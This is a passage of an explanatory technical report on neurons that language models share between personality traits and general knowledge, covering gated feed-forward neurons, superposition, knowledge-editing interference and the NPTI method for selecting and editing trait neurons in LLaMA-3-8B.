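# Neurons shared by personality and knowledge in language models, and the side effects of editing them

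## What are neurons, personality traits and edits in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, each of which takes a new value, its activation, at every token. Some neurons have different activations when the model writes like an outgoing person than when it writes like a shy one. Researchers can change the personality the model displays by finding these neurons and raising or suppressing their activations while the model runs. Such an edit can also make the model worse at tasks unrelated to personality.

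In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, to make it seem less open to experience, which roughly means less curious and imaginative. The model's score on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, fell from 75.36% to 9.33%. The editing method, NPTI, came from *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024). That paper tested the low-openness edit on the same model and reported a much smaller drop, from 77.9% to 73.8%. Both papers give the same number for the strength of the edit, so the reported strength doesn't explain why one loss was 4 points and the other 66.

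Zheng and colleagues attribute the damage to neurons used for both personality and general knowledge. Assessing that claim requires knowing what a single neuron contributes to the model's text and what the personality and arithmetic scores measure.

### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. In this report, "neurons" are the hidden units of the feed-forward network.

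Older feed-forward networks passed each unit's input through one simple function. Most current ones add a gate, a second quantity that controls how much of the unit's signal gets through. Noam Shazeer proposed the most common variant, SwiGLU, in 2020. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), it is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the computation of a single neuron. Each neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector v. Training sets these vectors, which then stay fixed for every text. Let x be the residual stream vector after a rescaling step. At each token, the neuron performs the following computation.

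1. Gate: take the dot product of g and x, which is large when x points in the direction of g, and pass it through the Swish function. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero.
2. Input: take the dot product of u and x, and leave it as it is.
3. Product: multiply the two results. This single number is the activation, a.
4. Output: multiply the vector v by a, and add the result to the residual stream.

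For neuron number i, with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), this gives

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

and the feed-forward network as a whole adds the sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

to the residual stream. In an implementation the gate vectors form one matrix, the input vectors another and the output vectors a third, so that three matrix multiplications handle all the neurons of a layer at once.

Suppose the gate's dot product is 3 and the input's is 2. Swish turns 3 into about 2.86, and multiplying by 2 gives an activation of about 5.7. If the input's dot product is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. If the gate's dot product is −3, Swish gives about −0.14, so the neuron adds or subtracts very little. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate vector matches "a verb should come next" and whose input and output vectors both match the word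 "review". This neuron is nearly inactive unless the context calls for a verb, in which case it strengthens any existing leaning for or against "review".

A neuron is a hidden unit with one activation per token and a fixed output vector. Editing the activation can scale or flip the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, but can't otherwise change its direction. If the same vector makes a reply sound incurious and also helps compute a sum, the edit affects both. We should expect this kind of overlap under superposition, where a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions across many neurons.

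LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model that often serves as a second test case, has 18,944 in each of its 28 layers, or 530,432 in all.

Papers measure a neuron's activation at different steps. Deng and colleagues measure it at the gate and count the neuron as active whenever the gate's value is above zero. Zheng and colleagues measure it after the product. A neuron with a large positive gate value can still have a strongly negative value after the product, so a neuron that Deng and colleagues count as active may be subtracting its output vector.

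### What personality means, and how researchers score it

In this research, "personality" means a pattern in generated text and doesn't imply that a model has feelings or a self. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the subject, looked for this pattern in the opinions that models express. For example, when asked about the band Coldplay, a model with high neuroticism might reply that the hype makes it "feel a little overwhelmed".

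Most studies describe the pattern with the Big Five, a model from psychology that places people on five continuous scales, each covering several narrower facets. The table lists the facets that Deng and colleagues used and their adjective for the low end of each scale.

| Trait | Facets | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, artistic interests, emotionality, adventurousness, intellect, liberalism | closed |
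| Conscientiousness | self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline, cautiousness | unconscientious |
| Extraversion | friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking, cheerfulness | introverted |
| Agreeableness | trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty, sympathy | disagreeable |
| Neuroticism | anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation, vulnerability | calm |

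Researchers usually score a trait by asking the model open questions and having a second language model, the judge, rate the answers. Deng and colleagues used about 90 questions per trait. Each question describes a situation and asks what the respondent would feel or do. ChatGPT rated how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 1 to 5, and rated fluency separately. They added the average for the high-trait edit to the average for the low-trait edit, so the maximum is 10.

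An unedited model should score about 6 on this scale. For example, an answer that scores 4 for extraversion should score about 2 for introversion, for a total of 6. Zheng and colleagues measured an average of 5.99 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the edit strength at zero. The usable range therefore runs from about 6 to 10, and a score of 8 is about halfway.

A judge model's average score over ninety answers is much safer to rely on than its rating of a single answer, but I would not rely on a difference of a tenth of a point. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of judge models rated the same 300 replies. For single replies, the correlations between their ratings ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness across five qualities. Agreement rose substantially when ratings were averaged for each model.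 Those qualities are not the Big Five, so the figures are only a rough guide to Big Five ratings. For the Big Five, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports moderate to strong agreement between two judge models, but treats the scores as estimates that have not been validated against human readers. People do not always agree either. When Deng and colleagues had five students rank answers from different methods, any two students ordered a pair of answers the same way 65% to 87% of the time.

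The other way to score a trait is to give the model a questionnaire written for people, such as the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) or the 300-item IPIP-NEO-300, and score its answers. The main objection is that the items make it obvious which trait they measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the probabilities that the same models gave to prewritten replies to real users' queries. Human raters had already linked each reply to particular traits. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits in much the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.77), but BFI-44 and the reply probabilities agreed only weakly (0.26). A ranking of only five traits is a coarse measure, and single models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. However, the models' answers also became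 less consistent when Song and colleagues reworded items to hide the trait, which separately supports the objection.

Questionnaire scores are also poor predictors of how a model behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from human studies, close to the 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but barely changed its tendency to give in to a user's opinion.

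The Big Five may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that in people, too, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about .20. In its tests on 11 models, questions about the model's intentions in the task predicted behaviour within the same conversation about as well as they do in people, while Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. Judge ratings of open answers avoid the give-away items, but they too measure how a model sounds, and a model that sounds disagreeable may not act that way.

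### Four ways to change a trait

The neuron formula helps to keep the methods apart, because each of them changes a different part of it.

**Prompting** changes x and leaves the weights as they are. The added text alters the vectors that reach each layer. The prompt can use a single adjective ("you are an introverted person") or give a full description of a character.

**Fine-tuning** changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired personality. Deng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weight matrices.

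**Weight editing** also changes the weights, but is meant to make a local change using very little data. Mao and colleagues tried MEND, a method for editing facts from a single input-output pair, on a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters. The edited model often wrote text that wasn't fluent. Even when its replies were fluent, a classifier choosing among three traits recognised the intended one only 29.8% of the time. The figure was 72% when examples were put in the prompt instead.

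**Activation editing** changes neuron activations or the residual stream while the model runs. It leaves the weights unchanged, so stopping the edit restores the model's original behavior. NPTI and DPN-LE change the activations of selected neurons. Other methods add a steering vector, usually a difference of mean activations, to the whole residual stream.

On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Deng and colleagues measured an average trait score of 8.39 out of 10 with the single-adjective prompt, 9.43 with the full-description prompt, 9.61 with fine-tuning and 9.43 with their activation edit. The edit matched the full-description prompt on average, but its scores varied less from answer to answer (a variance of 0.49 against 0.83), and it did not require training the model.

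### Tests of general capability

To measure an edit's side effects, researchers run the edited model on standard tests. The baselines below are scores for unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The TriviaQA and HotpotQA scores come from Zheng and colleagues, and the CommonsenseQA and IFEval scores come from Deng and colleagues.

| Test | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | solve an arithmetic word problem in several steps | 75.36% or 77.9% correct, depending on the paper |
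| TriviaQA | recall a fact | exact match 66.4, F1 60.60 |
| HotpotQA | combine several facts to answer one question | exact match 13.0, F1 25.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | choose the answer that fits everyday knowledge | 76.5% correct |
| IFEval | follow explicit instructions about the form of a reply | 75.8% under strict scoring, 81.5% under loose |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. An exact match earns full F1, so under the usual definitions the F1 score cannot be lower than the exact match score. F1 is nevertheless lower in the TriviaQA baseline, presumably because the two scores use different matching rules. It is therefore safer to compare each score before and after an edit than to compare the two scores with each other.

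The tests also differ in how far their scores can drop. The HotpotQA baseline is 13, so even a very harmful edit can't lower exact match by more than 13 points. GSM8K starts much higher, so its score can fall much further. Its answers also depend on a chain of written steps, and one mistake can make the result wrong, whereas a trivia answer is a few words long. A large loss in arithmetic and a small one in trivia therefore don't necessarily mean that the edit hit "arithmetic neurons" and missed the neurons that carry facts.

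Zheng and colleagues write that neurons connect personality traits with general knowledge, but their edited models' scores fell most on GSM8K, which they describe as a test of mathematical reasoning. "General capability" is a more accurate term for the whole set of abilities tested, because factual recall is only one of them.

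## Why would one neuron serve several functions?

Training adjusts all of a language model's weights together to improve its prediction of the next token, without reserving any neuron for a single purpose. Many neurons end up polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input or planned output that the model represents, such as "this text sounds anxious". One explanation is that the model has more features to represent than neurons. Another is that random starting weights can tie two features to the same neuron by chance, even when there are neurons to spare. Both explanations can apply to the same model, but adding neurons helps much more when the cause is a shortage of neurons than when it is chance.

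### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the shortage in networks so small that they could choose every feature themselves. Their basic network compresses a list x of n feature values into m neurons and then rebuilds the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h holds the values of the m neurons, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. In the training data, each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error of the rebuilt list, with more weight on the more important features.

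When the features were active most of the time, a network with five features and two neurons represented only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. When the features were sparse (rarely active), equally important and each active 5% of the time, the network represented all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon. Representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, activity in one feature produces a weak false signal in others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

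Sparsity makes the interference tolerable. If two independent features are each active at 1% of tokens, both are active at only one token in 10,000. If the features become half as common, the benefit of representing each one falls by half, but clashes between them fall to a quarter. ReLU also removes negative false signals, and a negative constant in b removes small positive ones. A linear network has no such filter, and it never gains from representing more features than it has neurons.

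Many features of language are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models know about several of them, although their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Models also have plenty of room for such features because, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) notes, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

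Elhage and colleagues then showed that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained networks with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron handled a single one, but when they were sparse, many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, so a researcher who looks only at those activations would miss the secondary features.

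The networks also tended to give features that usually occurred together perpendicular directions when there was room, and to overlap the directions of features that never occurred together, preferably with opposite signs. An anxious tone and a multiplication fact seldom matter at the same token, so by this logic a model loses little by overlapping them. An edit that raises the activity of the anxious-tone neurons at every token would remove that protection by adding the trait to arithmetic answers, where it was almost always absent during training.

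Applying these results from toy networks to personality is an inference. Elhage and colleagues expect polysemantic neurons and superposition to occur in real models too, but they are much less certain that the geometry will be the same.

### Two neurons, three features

When three features are equally important and equally sparse, the best way to fit them into two neurons is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two directions. Each feature then has two thirds of a dimension to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the term "capacity" for this kind of share. Let the three directions be:

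| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious tone | 1 | 0 |
| An arithmetic fact, such as 7 × 8 = 56 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A third feature, such as a place name | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network reads out a feature by taking the dot product of the neuron values with that feature's direction. When only the fact is active, the neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87. The readout is then 1 for the fact and −0.5 for each of the other two features. ReLU turns both negative numbers into zero, so the network recovers the fact perfectly.

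Adding 1 to neuron 1 changes the three readouts by +1, −0.5 and −0.5, whichever features are active. The next table shows the readouts before ReLU when the fact is active.

| Edit | Anxious tone | Arithmetic fact | Place name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Raise neuron 1 by 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Raise neuron 1 by 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

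Someone looking for anxiety neurons would pick neuron 1, because its value is highest when the tone is anxious. Raising that value by 1 halves the fact's readout, and raising it by 2 reduces the readout to zero. Setting the value to zero removes only a quarter of the readout, because neuron 1 contributed 0.25 (its value of −0.5 times its weight of −0.5).

In this example, suppressing anxiety can insert a false fact, whereas strengthening it can erase a real one. If no feature is active and an edit lowers neuron 1 by 1, the readouts for the fact and the place name both rise to 0.5, so the network detects both when neither is present.

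Editing both neurons together helps only partly. A move of length 1 along (0.87, 0.5) leaves the fact's readout unchanged because it is perpendicular to the fact's direction, but it raises anxious tone by 0.87 and lowers the place name by the same amount. The three directions add up to zero, so the changes in the three readouts must too, and no edit to these two neurons can raise anxious tone without changing at least one of the other two. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and therefore many more harmless directions, which null-space constraints are meant to use.

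The negative entries in the example are realistic, since gated neurons can take negative values, but the example is too small to show how tiny overlaps add up. Elhage and colleagues tested this with adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause an error, and limited the alteration to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, because small changes to many other features could together shift an important one. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe the unwanted connections from superposition as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example at a time. Someone who edits a trait has a similar difficulty, since a test on personality questions doesn't show which other features the edit has moved.

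### Neurons that share features by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has more than enough neurons for all its features. Their preliminary write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes how this happens in a small network much like the one above, but with a penalty on total activation.

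1. The weights start at random, so each feature has a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others.
2. Training enlarges each weight in proportion to its size, because this improves the rebuilt list. The penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Weights above a certain threshold therefore grow, and weights below it fall to zero.
3. The threshold rises as the small weights disappear, until each feature has only one neuron left.
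4. Sometimes two features end up on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature triggers a false signal for the other, and training pushes one or both off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the false signals, and the neuron keeps both features.

With m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting out most strongly tied to the same neuron. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so we expect about n²/(2m) collisions. Half of these have opposite signs, which leaves about n²/(4m) shared neurons. Suppose a layer as wide as those of LLaMA-3-8B, with 14,336 neurons, represented only 1,000 features. It would have about 35 collisions and 17 shared neurons, despite having 14 neurons for every feature. Such sharing would become rare only if the number of neurons approached the square of the number of features. In the toy network, the number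 of shared neurons closely followed the n²/(4m) prediction.

It is less clear how often this happens in a language model. Developers seldom train with that penalty on activations, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. They also never gave their preliminary network two features at once. One reader objected that shared neurons would become much rarer, and might vanish, if features sometimes coincided. The reply was that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, which is plausible, but no experiment supported it. Lecomte and colleagues leave open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from chance and how much from a shortage of neurons.

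Whether splitting a shared neuron is a good repair depends on why it is shared. If it is shared by chance, its features don't need to share it. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating such a neuron, halving the output of each copy, adding a little noise to the copies' incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. If the neuron is shared because the model is short of neurons, splitting it uses up a neuron that another feature needs.

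### Three meanings of "multifunctional"

A neuron can affect both a personality score and an arithmetic score without responding to two unrelated features. "Multifunctional" covers several situations, and editing the neuron would have different consequences in each.

The triangle is an example of unrelated features in one neuron. In this case, editing the trait should damage a scattered set of facts whose directions happen to overlap with the trait's. A model trained from different starting weights might lose different facts. The two sets wouldn't be completely different, because which features share neurons also depends on which features occur together. Strengthening and suppressing the trait should push a given fact's readout in opposite directions. Since the trait and the fact have different directions, a more precise edit could in principle change one without changing the other.

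Alternatively, both behaviours may use one general function. Suppose a neuron makes replies sound confident. The model would use it both to express a calm personality and to commit to an answer after working through a problem. Suppressing the neuron would make the model sound more anxious, and might also make it hedge or abandon correct calculations. If this explanation is right, the damage should be similar across models and affect every task that requires a firm answer. Choosing neurons or directions more precisely wouldn't help, because there is only one function to edit. Instead, the edit would have to apply during conversation and stop during calculation.

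A neuron that seems to serve several functions may serve a single, very simple one. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may look polysemantic because the texts that activate it contain the same word in different senses. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "mean" would be active for both "a mean remark" and "the mean of five numbers". A researcher could easily conclude that it links disagreeableness with arithmetic.

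In other cases, the features occur together in text. Anxious people often write about illness, so a neuron that responds to medical terms will be more active in anxious writing than in calm writing. A method that compares the two kinds of text would select this neuron, even if it has no effect on tone. Suppressing it might remove some of the model's medical knowledge without making its replies any calmer. Such a neuron only appears to serve both functions. Editing it alone, then measuring both tone and medical knowledge, would show whether it affects both.

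Frequent co-occurrence can also lead to real sharing. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two correlated features and room for only one, it represented their sum and ignored their difference. An edit to a neuron that represents the sum changes both features, and no edit elsewhere can separate them, because the network doesn't represent their difference. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes a related argument about sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. It argues that features mix because they are often active together, whether or not they are positively correlated. Two independent features that each occur in half of all texts are uncorrelated, but they still occur together in a quarter of them.

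Counting shared neurons isn't enough to distinguish these cases. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that activated most strongly for positive film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and the 30% that activated most strongly for negative ones. The two groups overlapped by more than 60%, which the paper describes as a high degree of polysemanticity, but two random selections of 30% would also overlap by about 30%. Positive and negative reviews also have the same subject and much of the same vocabulary, so many of the shared neurons may have a single function used in processing both.

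### How a weight edit affects other inputs

Methods for replacing a fact, such as ROME and MEMIT, usually change the neurons' output vectors instead of their activations. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives how much such an edit affects every other input.

Let k be the list of all neuron activations in a layer at one token, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. The layer's output is Wk. In this literature, k is a "key" and Wk is its "value". Suppose a subject, such as a person's name, produces the key kₑ, and the editor wants the layer to output vₑ for that key. The new matrix Ŵ must satisfy Ŵkₑ = vₑ and should otherwise change the layer's outputs as little as possible.

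Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. Let C = KKᵀ be the uncentered covariance matrix of the keys, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text. The derivation treats the original weights as the least-squares fit from keys to values.

1. For the original weights, this means WC = VKᵀ.
2. The condition Ŵkₑ = vₑ adds one term to the equation: ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkₑᵀ. Λ is a column vector that we still have to find.
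3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λkₑᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + ΛkₑᵀC⁻¹.
4. Multiplying by kₑ and setting the result equal to vₑ gives Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

At any other key k, the output therefore changes by

Ŵk − Wk = p × (vₑ − Wkₑ), where p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

p is the overlap between a key k and the edited key kₑ. At the edited key, p equals 1, so the output changes by the full amount. For a key with an overlap of 0.1, the output changes by a tenth of that amount. The edit leaves the output unchanged only for keys where kₑᵀC⁻¹k is zero.

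The factor C⁻¹ reduces the influence of common activation patterns. If neuron 1 is strongly active for most text and neuron 2 rarely is, the edit mainly changes neuron 2's output vector, which disturbs fewer inputs. The calculation is equivalent to an ordinary dot product after "whitening" the keys, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.

If the triangle's three directions are the keys, C is 1.5 times the identity matrix, and p is −0.5 for any two keys. Editing the output for anxious tone therefore moves the output for the arithmetic fact half as far in the opposite direction.

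Activation edits lack this safeguard. Adding a fixed amount to a neuron's activation at every token adds the same multiple of its output vector, whether the model is chatting or calculating. There is no overlap p to reduce the change for unrelated inputs, so any protection must come from how later layers respond or from a rule that limits when the edit applies.

### How much facts overlap in real models

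Hu and colleagues measured p in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, ranging from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In every layer, they calculated the overlap between every pair of 128 items from CounterFact, a dataset of facts for testing edits. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Most were close to zero, with positive and negative values balancing out, but a few were large.

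Hu and colleagues summarised each distribution of overlaps by its kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the centre and a few lie far out. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, and they conclude that larger models store facts with less superposition. Their plots support this, since the overlaps of larger models cluster more tightly around zero. Kurtosis alone is weaker evidence, because it wouldn't change if every overlap doubled. High kurtosis also means that a few pairs overlap far more than the rest, so most edits might be harmless while some do considerable damage.

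The largest overlaps may come from a shared last token rather than superposition. In the first layer, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap above 0.95 in four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit there that makes French the native language of one does the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Methods such as ROME take the key at the last token of the subject, and both surnames end in "-ovsky" and both version numbers in ".1". GPT-J's attention and feed-forward networks run in parallel, so the first feed-forward network has no information about earlier tokens. Two subjects with the same last token would then have identical keys, which would explain an overlap of exactly 1.00. In that case the neurons are responding to a piece of a word, and the two facts become distinct only in later layers.

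Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the same quantity in Llama 2 in *Keys to Robust Edits*, working at the same time as Hu and colleagues. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for passages whose keys were close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about Kobe Bryant, another basketball player. Rephrasing a subject usually reduced its key's overlap with the original from 1 to below 0.4. A key therefore depends on wording as well as meaning, so an edit can miss a paraphrase of its target and still change what the model says about someone else.

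A single edit nevertheless did little harm. With four editing methods, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept between 91% and 96% of related facts. Hu and colleagues are concerned with long series of edits. They argue that the interference adds up in proportion to the number of edits. If the effects had random directions, many would partly cancel, and the total would grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of that number.

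Overlap is only part of what goes wrong in a long series of edits, because the weights can also grow. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) measured the norm of the weight matrix in one layer of GPT-J over 10,000 edits. Without protection, the norm grew from 105.51 to 20,946.66, about 200-fold. After that much change, even a very small overlap can seriously distort an output. Protecting the directions in which the original matrix has its strongest effects kept this growth much lower.

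In *DeltaEdit*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether less overlap between keys prevents the decline. They split each edit into a vector that determines which keys trigger it and a vector that determines how the output changes. Interference depends on how strongly other keys trigger an edit, and on whether the output changes from different edits point the same way. On GPT-2 XL, the editing method AlphaEdit caused much less unwanted triggering than MEMIT and performed better, but its success rate still fell considerably as edits accumulated. Because some unwanted triggering remained, this result is compatible with the formula for p. However, it suggests that overlap between keys is too narrow an explanation to be "the fundamental reason" for failure, as Hu and colleagues call it.

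All these measurements compare facts with other facts, so they don't show how far the keys for anxious writing overlap with those for arithmetic. The second factor Cao and colleagues identified may matter more for personality. We have no particular reason to expect edits to a thousand unrelated facts to push the output in the same direction. A personality edit changes many neurons to produce one trait, so their effects on the output probably reinforce one another. This strengthens the trait, but it would also strengthen any side effect the neurons have in common.

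## How are the neurons behind a personality trait found and edited?

Researchers find trait neurons by running a model on sets of texts that differ in personality and looking for neurons whose activations differ between the sets. Studies have measured this difference in three ways: how often a neuron is active, how well its activation sorts sentences by trait, and how much its average activation differs between the sets. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the three measures lead to quite different conclusions about how many trait neurons there are and how much the traits share them.

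### PersonalityBench

NPTI needs text in which one model displays opposite personalities. To obtain it, Deng and colleagues built PersonalityBench, a set of 180,000 open questions, about 36,000 for each Big Five trait. GPT-4o wrote each question from a facet of the trait (such as friendliness), a behaviour from the IPIP-NEO-300 questionnaire (such as making friends easily) and an everyday topic (such as travel). They told it to describe a detailed dilemma and to avoid words such as "excited" that hint at an answer. GPT-4o then revised the questions to bring out the trait more clearly.

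The model answers each question while playing a persona. Zheng and colleagues, who reuse the collection, count 80 persona descriptions for each end of each trait. One question offers a choice between a group fitness class and exercising alone at home. The model replied "I'm all about that group fitness vibe!" when given an extraverted description, and that it preferred to exercise at home on its own terms when given an introverted one.

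Five students checked 400 questions, half of them from the separate test set. They judged whether people at opposite ends of a trait would answer each question differently. A majority accepted 90% of the extraversion questions and 99% of the agreeableness questions, with the other traits in between. Questions that separate people this clearly make trait neurons easier to find. However, they are all about feelings and choices, so they don't show what the same neurons do in an arithmetic problem.

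### How often a neuron is active

While the model writes its answers, NPTI records every neuron's gate value at each generated token. A neuron's activation probability for a persona is the share of tokens at which this value is above zero:

P = (generated tokens with a gate value above zero) / (all generated tokens)

δ = P for the high-trait persona − P for the low-trait persona

NPTI classes a neuron as high-trait if its δ is above 10 percentage points and as low-trait if its δ is below −10 points. Suppose a neuron is active at 45% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 30% of those in introverted answers. Its δ is the difference, 15 points, so it is a high-trait neuron for extraversion. Deng and colleagues show that the values of one real neuron, number 12,975 in layer 15, are mostly above zero when the model plays an agreeable person and mostly just below zero when it plays a disagreeable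 one. The search takes 0.11 seconds per question on a single GPU, or about 66 minutes for a trait's 36,000 questions.

With this many tokens, a 10-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bigger problem is that the rule favours some kinds of neuron over others. It counts active tokens but ignores how strong the activation is, so a neuron that is active equally often for both personas, but twice as strongly for one, has a δ of zero. The threshold is also the same for rarely and frequently active neurons. A neuron that is active at 8% of the tokens in anxious answers and never in calm ones would be a very specific sign of neuroticism, but it doesn't reach 10 points. A neuron that is active at 90% of tokens for one persona and 75% for the other does, although it is active in most of the text either way. The rule therefore tends to select frequently active neurons, which seem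 more likely than rarely active ones to have other functions as well.

NPTI also selects many neurons. Zheng and colleagues' counts for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct range from 10,278 neurons for high conscientiousness to 31,790 for low openness, with averages of 21,223 for the high ends of the traits and 22,140 for the low ends. They list these as the neurons modified in each direction, but NPTI changes both groups whichever way it pushes a trait, which suggests that the figures are group sizes. If so, an average edit changes about 43,000 neurons, or 9.5% of the total, and an openness edit changes nearly 60,000, or 13%.

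### The edit rule

To strengthen a trait, NPTI replaces the value n of each selected neuron at every token:

- Low-trait neurons: n becomes min(0, n). This sets positive values to zero and leaves negative ones alone.
- High-trait neurons: n becomes n + γ × a₉₅ × f(δ).

All other neurons keep their values. To induce the opposite personality, the two groups swap roles. Deng and colleagues took the idea of silencing the opposing group from earlier work on languages, in which silencing the neurons for one language barely affected the others. Silencing may work less well for personality, because a model can write in French without using its German neurons, but every reply has some tone.

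In the formula, a₉₅ is the neuron's own 95th percentile, a level that it exceeded at only 5% of tokens. The edit strength γ is 1.4 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The weight f gives neurons with larger differences a larger increase:

f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

The table shows the resulting increases with γ at 1.4.

| Difference between personas | Weight f | Increase, as a multiple of a₉₅ |
|---|---|---|
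| 10 points | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 15 points | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 24 points | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 30 points | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| 50 points | 0.97 | 1.36 |

Even a neuron that barely passes the threshold rises by about half its 95th percentile, a₉₅. Deng and colleagues write that using a₉₅ keeps the edit within each neuron's upper bounds, but the increase is added to the neuron's existing value. If a₉₅ is 2 and the difference is 30 points, a neuron already at 2 rises to about 4.3, more than twice a level it rarely exceeded before.

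Since Deng and colleagues define a neuron's value at the gate, the increase comes before the multiplication by the input's dot product, u · x. For an output vector v, the edit therefore adds

γ × a₉₅ × f(δ) × (u · x) × v

to the residual stream. Because u · x changes from token to token, NPTI is a little more sensitive to context than an edit that adds the same vector everywhere. But it also opens gates that would otherwise have stayed closed, so neurons that would have been almost silent during a calculation now contribute to it.

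### Trait scores and fluency

For the test, the edited model received a neutral instruction to answer as a real person, with no persona description. The questions came from a different source, SocialIQA, a dataset about social situations. The table gives the scores Deng and colleagues reported for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The maximum is 10, and an unedited model should score about 6.

| Trait | NPTI | One-adjective prompt | Full-description prompt | Fine-tuning |
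|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.72 | 9.68 | 9.87 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.24 | 9.24 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.86 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 7.18 | 9.54 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 6.31 | 9.21 | 9.66 |
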